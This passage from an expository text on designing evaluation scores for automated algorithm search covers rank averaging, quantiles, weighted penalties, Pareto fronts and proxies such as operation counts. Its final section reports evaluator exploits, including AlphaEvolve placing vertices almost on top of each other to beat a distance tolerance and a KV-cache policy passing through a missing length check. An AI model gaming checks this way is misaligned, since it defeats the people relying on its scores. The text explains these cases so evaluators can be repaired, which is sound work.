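Another way to avoid problems with units and outliers is to rank the candidates on each instance and average the ranks. This works even when one instance is scored in seconds and another in kilometres. However, each candidate's score then depends on which other candidates are in the comparison.

Suppose algorithm X beats algorithm Y on three of five instances, so X has the better average rank. The search then adds algorithm Z, which ranks last on those three instances and between Y and X on the other two. Y now has the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8 for X, although neither algorithm's performance has changed.

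| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on each of the three instances | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank on each of the two instances | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks with Z | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Sum of ranks without Z | 7 | 8 | – |

Y now wins, even though X and Y have not changed and Z is worse than both overall. The SAT competition's purse system had the same defect.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe a version that is more likely in practice. A researcher compares a new algorithm A with an established one, B, and includes a few weaker variants of A. Whenever B wins an instance, A comes second. Whenever A wins, the variants also finish ahead of B, which comes last. If there are k variants and B beats A on a share p of the instances, then

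average rank of A = 1 + p

average rank of B = 1 + (k + 1)(1 − p)

If the comparison also includes three slightly worse variants of A, then A has a better average rank than B as long as B beats it on fewer than 80% of the instances. An automated search produces such variants constantly, because most of its new candidates are small changes to the current best. Average rank can therefore favor a group of near-copies over a better algorithm that is unlike them.

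Benavoli and colleagues found the same effect in tests of statistical significance. On 54 real datasets, they compared the same two classifiers alongside each of ten possible pairs of other classifiers. The difference between the first two was significant with seven of the pairs and not with the other three. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. A search can follow the same principle by scoring each candidate against a fixed reference.

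Average rank and average cost also give different orderings in published comparisons of language-model systems. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, tested heuristics on 16 kinds of vehicle routing problem. Among the existing methods, MoH had the lowest average cost (22.39, against 22.47 for HSEvo), but HSEvo had the better average rank (3.97, against 4.16). The reported spreads in cost, ±0.62 and ±0.27, are much larger than the difference of 0.08, so the data don't show clearly which method is better. Their own method did best on both measures. During its search, it divides a candidate's cost on each kind of problem by the cost of a simple fixed heuristic, which puts the costs on one scale without making them depend on the other candidates.

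### Quantiles and the worst case

A quantile score is the time within which a candidate solves a given share of the instances. The median is the 50% quantile. Users who have promised, for example, an answer within a minute for 95% of requests can score candidates on that promise. Performance on the remaining 5% then has no effect on the score. For P, Q and R, the 80% quantile selects R (0.1 seconds), the 90% quantile selects P (1 second), and any higher quantile selects Q, the only candidate that solves all ten instances. Measuring a high quantile takes many instances, since the 95% quantile of 20 instances depends on only one or two of them.

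At the extreme, the score is an algorithm's worst result on any instance. This suits users for whom one bad failure outweighs many small gains, but it is a coarse guide for a search, because candidates all tie if each times out on at least one instance. The score also covers only the sampled instances, and a random sample may miss those on which an algorithm does worst.

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) deliberately searched for the difficult instances. It started from a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths and routes the rest optimally. It is fast but does badly when a few large demands share bottlenecks with many small ones. An analysis tool, MetaOpt, found inputs on which the heuristic fell far short of the optimum. The paper's system, Robusta, then kept a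 new candidate only if it reduced the largest shortfall on the training inputs, or matched it with sufficiently different code.

They compared Robusta with FunSearch on 1,500 held-out inputs, repeating each experiment 20 times. The shortfalls are percentages of the original heuristic's.

| | Robusta | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall | 0.5% | 14% |
| Mean shortfall | 0.01% | 2.07% |
| Running time relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.96 |

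The average improved along with the worst case, although one would expect a trade-off between them. The held-out inputs also appear to be adversarial, so the mean reflects performance on difficult traffic, and the effect on ordinary traffic remains unclear. Karimi and colleagues warn that the average may not always improve. The running times are similar partly because all candidates had the same time limit.

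The comparison also changed more than the score, because Robusta gave the language model suggestions on how to fix the failures and evolved a separate heuristic for each of five regions of the input space. One of these heuristics serves large demands first, which helps in its region but is slower and makes mistakes more harmful elsewhere. The operator therefore has to recognise which region the current traffic belongs to, or run several heuristics and take the best result. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the heuristic it analyses, and the language model couldn't supply one for each new program, so the researchers reused the inputs that were bad for the original heuristic. This means the new heuristics may have worse cases that nobody has found.

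### Weighted sums and penalties

When there are several goals, the usual approach is to score each one separately and add up the results with weights:

score = w₁ × S₁ + w₂ × S₂ + w₃ × S₃

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its guidance for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may raise one easy sub-score without improving the others. Suppose the delivery company gives a candidate algorithm one point for each percent it cuts from route length and one for each percent it cuts from computing time. Good candidates might shorten the routes by 3%. A candidate that stops early can cut computing time by 90%, which earns far more points even if the routes get 3% longer.

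Google Cloud advises lowering the weight of the dominant sub-score, which may take two or three trial runs, and calculating beforehand how a few typical outcomes would score. This will reveal a gross imbalance but not the right weights, which can be set from prices. If each 1% of route length costs the company $200 a day and all the computing costs $5 a day, the weights should be 200 for each percent of route length and 0.05 for each percent of computing time. If stopping early cuts computing time by 90% and makes routes 3% longer, it then saves $4.50 a day and loses $600. More generally, the score can be the average of a utility function that depends on both the time taken and the quality of the answer.

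By contrast, a penalty for breaking a rule is often too small. Suppose the company subtracts 25 points for each address that a route misses and one point for each kilometre driven. Two farms lie in the same remote valley. Skipping one saves only 5 km, so the penalty outweighs the saving. Skipping both saves 80 km and loses only 50 points, so the best-scoring routes leave out the valley. Google Cloud recommends raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are invalid whatever their score.

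Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, and penalties that shrink as a solution gets closer to being valid. It also suggests scores of −10,000 or −100,000 for failures. Rejecting every invalid candidate would be safe, but it would rule out partial credit.

An evaluator can follow both pieces of advice by subtracting a large fixed amount from every invalid candidate and a smaller amount for each violation. All invalid candidates then rank below all valid ones, and among themselves they rank by how close they are to being valid. But a nearly perfect solution with one small fault also ranks below a poor valid one, so the search may discard it. A milder penalty during the search, with a strict check before anyone uses the result, avoids this.

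Some goals work better as limits than as terms in a sum. For example, a company gains nothing from saving memory if its program already fits on its machines, but a program that exceeds the available memory is useless.

### Keeping the best trade-offs

Some reasonable compromises can never be selected by a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose candidate A scores 10 for speed and 0 for quality, C scores 0 and 10, and B scores 4 on both. A company that needs some of each would prefer B. But if the weights add up to 1, B's weighted score is always 4, and at least one of A and C scores 5 or more.

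The alternative is to keep every candidate that no other candidate *dominates*. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto front*, which includes A, B and C. The user then chooses from the front, which restores some of the judgement that automated search normally removes.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, built a system of this kind called MEoH. It scores each program on running time and on the gap between its solutions and a reference value. MEoH then uses a separate score to decide which programs to keep. A program starts at 0 and loses points for each program that dominates it, losing more if their code is similar, so a program with unusual code can survive for a while even if it isn't yet competitive.

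Yao and colleagues compared MEoH with EoH, a similar system that optimises only the gap. The bin packing results below are for the bin size that both systems used during the search.

| Number of items | EoH gap | EoH time | MEoH gap | MEoH time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.753% | 1.4 s | 1.387% | 0.19 s |
| 10,000 | 0.537% | 5.1 s | 0.651% | 0.65 s |
| 100,000 | 0.391% | 503 s | 0.080% | 59 s |
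| Average | 0.560% | 170 s | 0.706% | 20 s |

MEoH's program is seven to nine times as fast at every instance size. It packs much worse on the smallest instances and better on the largest, so its average gap is slightly worse. The largest instances account for almost all of the average time.

For the travelling salesman problem with 100 cities, one MEoH program matched the gap of EoH's program (0.109% against 0.113%) but took 1.4 seconds instead of 22. Another MEoH program took 0.18 seconds, with a gap of 3.69%. With 1,000 cities, the first MEoH program was still about ten times faster than EoH's, but its gap was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% for EoH's.

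Yao and colleagues tested whether a user could get the same choice by stopping a single good program earlier or later. They ran EoH's best program for different numbers of iterations. With 100 iterations, it was both slower and less accurate than every MEoH program on the front. With 2,000, it was about as accurate as the best of them but took around 20 times as long. On this problem, at least, the search found programs that differ in more than how long they run.

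*Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) argues that dominance is unreliable when results vary by chance, since a lucky run can make one program appear to dominate another. It also criticises MEoH's comparison of code structure, because two programs can look different but follow the same logic. It instead uses a language model to group programs by what they do.

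### An archive combined with a single score

In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used both a blended score and an archive of trade-offs in the same search. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and its heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal. A well-informed heuristic lets the planner examine fewer states, but usually takes longer on each one.

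The number of tasks solved is the standard score in planning, but it changes too rarely to guide a search. Gestrin and Seipp therefore gave each solved task 0.25 points for being solved and up to 0.75 for speed:

points = 0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − log t / log T)

Here t is the solving time and T is the time limit, which was at least 30 seconds. A task solved within a second scores the full point, and an unsolved task scores zero. With these weights, solving one task within a second adds as much to the score as solving four just before the limit.

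They judged that a single number "collapses that tradeoff prematurely", so they sorted the candidate heuristics into a 4 × 4 grid by informedness and speed. Each cell kept only the candidate with the highest score. A slow, well-informed heuristic therefore competed only with similar ones and could still serve as a parent for new heuristics.

The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks, and the best of 19 existing heuristics solved 352. The tasks came from domains that the search had never used, and each had a 30-minute limit. Gestrin and Seipp chose the evolved heuristic by its test results, so luck may account for part of the difference (see "Selecting the best of many on a noisy score"). Their experiments varied the starting heuristic and the language models' reasoning effort, but not the archive, so they don't show how much the grid contributed.

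The heuristic with the highest training score, 0.64, solved only 306 test tasks, 46 fewer than the best existing heuristic. It came from an earlier run with different settings and may have suited the training domains better than the test domains, but the score is also a likely cause. The score heavily rewarded speed, and this heuristic was very quick on the tasks it could solve. It ran out of time on only 7 test tasks but ran out of memory on 358. The memory limit was 8 GB in both training and testing, but a planner that examines states quickly can fill far more memory in 30 minutes than in a training run that may last only 30 seconds.

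## Cheap stand-ins for practical performance

The scores in the previous sections require the evaluator to measure what the user cares about. Often it can't, or doing so would take more resources than the search has. The delivery company wants good routes for 500 customers on real streets, but its evaluator may run each candidate for ten seconds on 50 addresses, with travel times from a map. The result is a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because measuring it is easier or takes fewer resources.

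Proxies are usually used because measuring practical performance takes too many resources, but running time is also hard to measure well. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* that it was very noisy. Their estimates of how much faster one program ran than a baseline varied from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because graphics chips change their clock speed as they work. Running time also depends on the setup. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) note in *Benchmarking in Optimization* that a benchmark arguably tests only one implementation, with its particular compiler and library versions. An operation count avoids both problems because it is exact and the same on every machine.

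### Counting multiplications or timing them

Matrix multiplication shows what such a count leaves out. Researchers have long scored methods for it by the number of multiplications they use, because these should account for nearly all of the time when a method is applied to large enough blocks. A method for 4×4 matrices also works on large matrices cut into a 4×4 grid of blocks, where each multiplication of numbers becomes a multiplication of blocks. Multiplying two m×m blocks takes about m³ operations by the standard method, while adding them takes only m².

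AlphaTensor, an early success in this field from Fawzi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treated the design of a method as a game in which each move adds one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. It reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. For 4×4 matrices it found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. For ordinary numbers it matched the 49 that come from applying Strassen's method twice, with more than 14,000 essentially different methods. The multiplication count cannot be used to choose among them.

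The researchers then added a reward to AlphaTensor's score for the measured speed of the finished method on a particular chip, either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or Google's TPU v2. The score still penalized each multiplication. They measured speed by multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each divided into 16 blocks. The speed reward applied only in the later stages of training, because the early methods used too many multiplications to be fast.

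| Method | Block multiplications | Speed-up on the V100 | Speed-up on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | – | – |
| Strassen's method applied twice | 49 | about 4.2% | 6.6% |
| AlphaTensor, tuned for the chip | 49 | 8.5% | 10.3% |

If running time depended only on the number of block multiplications, using 49 instead of 64 would make the program 31% faster. Strassen's method achieved less than a quarter of that gain on either chip, presumably because additions and data movement took up much of the time saved. AlphaTensor's tuned methods used no fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but they roughly doubled the gain on the V100 and raised it by more than half on the TPU.

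They also used more additions than Strassen's method. A designer who noticed the 14,000-way tie would probably have broken it by choosing the method with the fewest additions, and so rejected the faster ones. The extra additions added little running time because the compiler could merge them with neighbouring operations, an effect that operation counts don't include.

Timing also has a drawback, because the methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Google DeepMind advertised speed-ups of 10–20%. The V100 result in the table falls just short of that range, although the gains on the TPU were larger for bigger matrices. In Communications of the ACM, Fawzi called the hardware results a significant proof of concept, and distinguished them from putting the methods into real systems.

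### Program length as a measure of speed

A year later, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) described AlphaDev, another Google DeepMind system. AlphaDev writes short sorting routines in assembly language, where each instruction is one elementary step of the processor. Sorting programs call such routines millions of times to put three, four or five items in order. A routine can be scored by its measured running time or by its number of instructions, which is the obvious proxy for running time.

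To test whether a routine's length was a good stand-in for its running time, Mankowitz and colleagues generated correct routines of many lengths, timed them, and calculated the correlation between length and time.

| Routine | Correlation of length with time | AlphaDev's shortest | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 1.00 | 17 instructions | 18 |
| Exactly 4 items | 1.00 | 28 | 28 |
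| Exactly 5 items | 0.98 | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 items | 0.65 | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 items | −0.02 | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 items | −0.68 | 63 | 115 |

A routine for a fixed number of items executes every instruction each time it runs, so each extra instruction adds time. A routine for up to five items branches on how many items it receives and skips the instructions on the branches it doesn't take, so a long program can still be quick. For up to five items, longer programs tended to be faster, so a search for the shortest program would mostly have favored slower ones.

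For these routines, AlphaDev optimised measured time instead. Its evaluator used the fifth percentile of measurements from 100 machines, which largely excludes delays from other work on the machine. The resulting routines were 4% to 6% faster than the human benchmarks. The search for short programs had cut instructions by a much larger margin, 36% to 45%, though the two searches produced different routines. On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. Its program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12% less time.

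A proxy can also fail to show that an idea works well in practice. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) studied sorting networks, which make the same comparisons in the same order whatever the input. When they counted comparisons and swaps, they found no real advantage in using these networks inside Quicksort. But on actual processors the networks gave significant speed-ups, because they avoid branches and let the processor carry out several instructions at once.

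Even the seemingly perfect correlation for three items proved unreliable. AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine was one instruction shorter than the human benchmark, and its designers reported a brute-force proof that no shorter routine exists. Within weeks, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published a 14-instruction version with a loop and a 15-instruction version without one. AlphaDev used only a subset of the processor's instructions, and the proof probably covers only programs built from that subset.

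Neri's other counterexample matters more for choosing a score. A straightforward C++ routine, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine, depending on the processor and compiler. The correlation of 1.00 therefore held among the programs that one search procedure had generated, but not for a program from outside that group. A designer who checks a proxy on the output of an earlier search faces the same risk when the next search reaches new kinds of candidate.

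### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's result for 4×4 matrices, described in the first section, concerns the number of multiplications, which is 48. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the method had much practical value. It uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three multiplications of real numbers. Davis calculated that the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this particular objection with a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

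When the method is used once on a matrix cut into 16 blocks, removing one multiplication reduces the running time by at most 2%, and by less if the method needs more additions. On the TPU, AlphaTensor's tuned method was about 3.5% faster than Strassen's with the same number of multiplications. Rearranging the additions to suit the chip therefore saved more time than removing one multiplication could.

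The saving grows if the program applies the method again within each block, then within the blocks of that block, and so on. Each level multiplies the total by 48/49. Halving the number of multiplications takes 34 levels, which requires a matrix with at least 4³⁴ rows, or about 300 billion billion.

Davis found AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own systems more impressive, including a 1% cut in Gemini's training time from a better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications. For a user who wants faster programs, that figure matters more than the count of 48 multiplications because it is a measured time saving.

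### What an exponent leaves out

Theorists use an even coarser score than a count of operations. If an algorithm needs about c × n^e operations for an input of size n, they compare only the exponent e and ignore the constant c. The algorithm with the lower exponent always needs fewer operations once inputs are large enough, but the required size can exceed that of any input a computer will ever process.

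The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved on it only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the original version, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results with the proof checker Lean.

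If both algorithms had the same constant, the new one would be faster by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is less than 2%. The factor reaches two when

n^0.0008 = 2, so n = 2^(1/0.0008) = 2^1250

The same paper lowers the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, this doubles the speed only when the network has n = 2^2000 points, and the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The new algorithms are also much more complicated than the textbook ones, so their constant factors are probably larger.

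The theorems still matter because they refute two conjectures, which held that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be improved. Researchers had used these conjectures to argue that many other problems must be hard too. The links between the problems also work in reverse, so the new method immediately gave faster algorithms for many of them, including the comparison of tree-shaped data such as RNA structures. For refuting the conjectures, the exponent is the goal itself rather than a proxy, so any improvement is enough, however small.

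Even among theorists, the lowest exponent isn't always the most useful result. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that others improved the exponents within days, but suggests that understanding the idea may now matter more. Karingula and Lovett had already cut the explanation of the central step from about 18 pages to 7, with slightly worse exponents. A search that kept only the best exponent would have discarded their version. Chan and colleagues' algorithm for 3SUM avoids matrix multiplication, and their approach also extends to finding five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers with a given sum, which the original approach did not seem to do.

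The best known bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication fell much further. It had been about 2.37, the figure that Alman and Vassilevska Williams still give. OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). By that result, multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can have a lower exponent. With equal constants, a method with exponent 9/4 would need only about 1/150 as many operations as Strassen's method, whose exponent is about 2.81, for matrices with 8,192 rows.

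The earlier methods with an exponent of about 2.37 show that equal constants are a poor assumption here. By the same calculation, they should need a fiftieth of Strassen's operations at this size, but Davis called them completely impractical in 2025. The theorem is a major result in the theory of computation, but an engineer can't use it to choose which program to run. It also makes the exponent less useful as a score, because all methods that reach 9/4 now tie and any further improvement must come from factors that the exponent doesn't measure.

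### Short runs in place of long ones

Solver designers usually measure real running time but reduce computation by stopping runs early, at a time limit called the captime. With a tenth of the captime, a search can test up to ten times as many candidates or use up to ten times as many instances. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, measured how a shorter captime affects which candidate wins.

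They used three solvers, each with two sets of instances. For each combination, they ran the default setting and 999 random ones on all the instances, with a captime of 5 or 300 seconds. They could then use the recorded running times to replay a simple search under any shorter captime. They scored the setting the search chose on other instances at the full captime, using PAR-10. The table shows four of the six combinations.

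| Solver and instances | Full captime | Best random setting (PAR-10) | Effect of a shorter captime |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, auctions | 5 s | 0.86 s | At 0.5 s or 0.05 s, the chosen setting is worse than the default |
| SATenstein, graph colouring | 5 s | 0.043 s | Little or no loss at 0.5 s |
| SATenstein, quasi-groups | 5 s | 0.21 s | Little or no loss at 0.05 s |
| SPEAR, hardware verification | 300 s | 823 s | 3 s is the best choice for small budgets |

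On the verification problems, a captime of 3 seconds gave the best results when the whole search had less than 10,000 seconds, and a captime of 30 seconds was best with up to 800,000 seconds. The full 300 seconds gave the best results only beyond that, when the search had already tried all 1,000 settings.

Hutter and colleagues say short runs succeeded on the verification problems because the rankings were stable, with much the same settings doing well on every instance. But the rankings were also stable on the auction problems, where short runs failed badly. The number of runs that finish is a more likely explanation, because Hall and colleagues proved that a score based on running time contains no information if every run is capped. A given setting takes only about ten times as long on the hardest auction problem as on the easiest, and even the best setting averages 0.86 seconds, so a captime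 of half a second probably cuts off most runs. The verification problems differ in difficulty by a factor of more than 100,000, and many finish within 3 seconds.

The same difference determines how to divide a fixed amount of running time per candidate. With 150 seconds for each setting on the verification problems, running all 50 training instances for 3 seconds each worked best. With 100 seconds on the auctions, 20 instances at 5 seconds worked better than 200 at half a second. In most of the six combinations, the number of instances mattered more than the captime. Hutter and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using few instances and a long captime is often worse than using many instances and a short one.

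Finding the best candidate also requires shorter runs than ranking all of them. Hutter and colleagues applied their method to the ten finalists of the 2007 SAT Competition, which had a captime of 5,000 seconds. An accurate ranking needed long runs, but about 300 seconds was enough to identify a very good solver. An automated search needs only the best candidate, so it can usually use shorter runs than a competition.

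These results probably make short runs look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the random settings tested differ enormously. On the auctions, the best setting solved every instance and the worst solved none, and even a crude measurement can tell such settings apart. Late in a real search, most candidates are nearly identical, and one that makes slightly faster progress at first may still take slightly longer to finish.

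Designers can find out which kind of problem they have without running every setting at full length. Hutter and colleagues trained a statistical model on 10,000 runs, 0.5% of their auction data, and its predictions correctly showed that the full captime was best there. The model was less accurate for the verification problems, where its predictions didn't show the benefit of longer runs for large budgets.

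### Why short training runs favour cautious optimisers

The same shortcut causes a more systematic error in machine learning. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps to reduce its error, and researchers use automated search to design the rule that makes the adjustments. Testing each candidate rule on a full training run takes a lot of computation, so they often stop after a small part of the run. In 2018 Yuhuai Wu, Mengye Ren, Renjie Liao and Roger Grosse showed that this favours rules whose steps are far too small, and called the effect *short-horizon bias*.

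A simplified example shows how it arises. Suppose the error has two parts, both starting at 0.5. One part shrinks quickly in training but is noisy, so large steps keep overshooting and never reduce it below 0.167, while small steps reduce it to 0.026. The other part is free of noise but shrinks slowly, by about 1% per large step and 0.2% per small step.

| Steps | Total error with large steps | Total error with small steps |
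|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Small step sizes perform better for about the first 45 steps because they handle the noise better. After that, progress on the slow part matters more, and large step sizes perform better. An evaluator that stops at step 20 will therefore select small step sizes, however many times it repeats the test. Short runs were also misleading in the OneMax example in the section on solution quality, although there they favoured changes that were too large. Running the leading candidates for longer is the remedy in both cases.

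### Small instances in place of large ones

A search can also save time by testing on small instances, but this is risky because candidates' running times can grow at different rates. Suppose candidate A takes n²/100 milliseconds on an instance of size n and candidate B takes 20n. At n = 1,000, A takes 10 seconds and B takes 20. At n = 10,000, A takes 1,000 seconds and B takes only 200. Testing at two sizes would have shown the difference in growth, since doubling the size quadruples A's time but only doubles B's.

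Rankings can change with size even when growth rates are similar. Fawzi and colleagues found that AlphaTensor's methods also gave speed-ups on matrices larger than those used in the search. On the TPU, however, a method tuned on the larger size was better still:

| Rows in the matrix | Speed-up if tuned for 8,192 rows | Speed-up if tuned for 16,384 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 13.9% | 13.0% |
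| 16,384 | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Here the proxy did little harm, because someone who tuned on the smaller matrices and used the result on the larger ones would still get most of the available gain. The evolved bin-packing programs in the previous section are a more serious case, because the program with the larger gap at 5,000 items had the smaller gap at 100,000.

A large gain on a small input can nearly disappear, or become a small loss, on a large one. AlphaDev's routines were added to the sorting library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. On an Intel processor, the new code sorted five whole numbers in 71% less time than the old library code. For 262,144 whole numbers, the saving was about 1%, because the small routines handle only part of a large sort. With decimal numbers, the saving on five items was again 71%, but the new code was 1.2% slower on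 262,144.

How much a faster routine helps also depends on the program around it. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines inside two standard sorting algorithms. Most of the routines for a variable number of items gave no significant improvement. Combining the routines for exactly six, seven and eight items consistently sped up merge sort on arrays of 10,000 to a million items. The gain from optimising one part of a program should therefore be measured by timing the whole program.

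### A simulator in place of the real system

Some candidates can't be tested on the real system. The delivery company, for example, can't send out its vans a thousand times to compare a thousand routing programs. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues note that judging a solution in scheduling, container packing or chemical plant control may take a computer simulation or a physical experiment.

A simulator can rank candidates wrongly even if it is right on average. Suppose one customer closes at noon. In the simulator, route A reaches the customer at 11:58, while route B arrives at 11:40 but takes five minutes longer overall. If the simulator uses average travel times, both arrive in time and A gets the better score. On real streets, three-minute delays are common, so A often arrives too late. The search makes this worse because removing slack always improves the simulated score, so it tends to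 find routes that work only if nothing goes wrong. Drawing travel times at random from past records would correct this error but require more runs per candidate.

A simulator can still be an adequate proxy if someone checks its results afterwards. Novikov and colleagues used one to evolve a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. After Google introduced the rule, measurements confirmed the predicted gain, which Davis gives as 0.7% of computing resources. (Candidates may also find outright errors in a simulator, which the next section covers.)

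### When a proxy is safe

People often defend a proxy by pointing out that it correlates well with the real goal. A search returns only its top candidate, however, so what matters is whether the proxy ranks the best candidates correctly. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example with six candidates, where lower is better throughout:

| Candidate | True time | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
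|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| E | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| F | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Correlation with true time | | 0.9997 | 0.16 |
| Candidate selected | | B | A |

Proxy X has an almost perfect correlation but selects a candidate that is 30% slower than the best. Proxy Y ranks the best candidate first, so it doesn't matter that it ranks the four slow candidates in exactly the reverse order. A high correlation mostly shows that a proxy can separate good candidates from terrible ones, which is useful only early in a search.

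A proxy used only to draw up a shortlist doesn't have to rank the best candidate first, as long as at least one very good candidate makes the list. Mankowitz and colleagues used a proxy this way in a variant of AlphaDev for which timing every program would have taken far too long. The variant searched for short programs, and the researchers then timed all the correct ones it had found and took the fastest. With proxy X, timing the top two candidates would be enough to find A.

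Timing a shortlist can't recover candidates that the search never produced. For routines that sort up to five items, a search for short programs mostly explores programs that tend to be slow, so timing the results finds only the fastest of those. In that case the real measurement has to guide the search itself, at least in its later stages, as it did when AlphaTensor added measured speed to its count of multiplications. To find out whether this is necessary, a designer can time a sample of candidates that score well on the proxy, including some from outside the search, and compare their ranking by speed with their ranking by proxy score. (The section "Checking the score against the real goal" explains how to measure the agreement.) The designer should repeat this check during a long search, because a proxy that ranked the earlier best candidates correctly may not rank later ones correctly.

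## Candidates that exploit the evaluator

An *evaluator exploit* occurs when a candidate earns a high score through a fault in the evaluator's code, without doing the intended task. This differs from a misleading proxy, which can misdirect a search even when the evaluator measures it perfectly.

Suppose the delivery company's evaluator adds up the distances between the stops on a route but doesn't check that the route includes every address. A program that returns an empty route then scores a distance of zero, which no program that visits every address can beat. A program that finds the shortest routes on a map without traffic data may do badly on real streets, but its score correctly measures the length of its routes. Making the evaluator check for missing addresses would invalidate the first program's score but wouldn't change the second's.

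Many researchers call both problems *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, for instance, defines it as improving an easy-to-compute proxy without improving the true objective. But an exploit calls for repairing the measurement, rather than replacing it as one would a poor proxy.

An exploit doesn't require an intention to cheat. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in 2025 that for measurement it matters whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the AI model knew that it did. Some of the oldest examples come from searches that involved no language model.

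### Loose tolerances and incomplete checks

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which it found loopholes in the setup instead of real solutions. Terence Tao describes one case in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Computers usually store coordinates only approximately, so the evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by placing many of the vertices in almost the same spot.

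This works because of the triangle inequality. If four vertices lie within a trillionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any other point differ by at most that much. Two such clusters, far apart, would pass the test at all eight vertices. A stricter tolerance hardly helps, since the search can make the clusters tighter.

A similar fault arises when a condition covers infinitely many points and the evaluator tests only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of positivity. Suppose a function must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 1,001 evenly spaced points. A function that dips below zero only between those points passes. Few functions written by hand would do this, but if the dips improve the score, a search will keep functions that dip only between the tested points.

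*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2002 case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and the evaluator sampled the output for two milliseconds, or only 50 cycles of the target wave. One circuit got a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals happened to stay stable long enough to score well.

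Sometimes the evaluator lacks a check. The KV cache is the memory where a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which entries to keep when space is short. Each rule returned a list of entries, but the evaluator didn't check that the list had the permitted length. The search found a program that did no useful work but scored well because of this gap. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and ran the tests again.

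### Leaked answers and access to the scoring code

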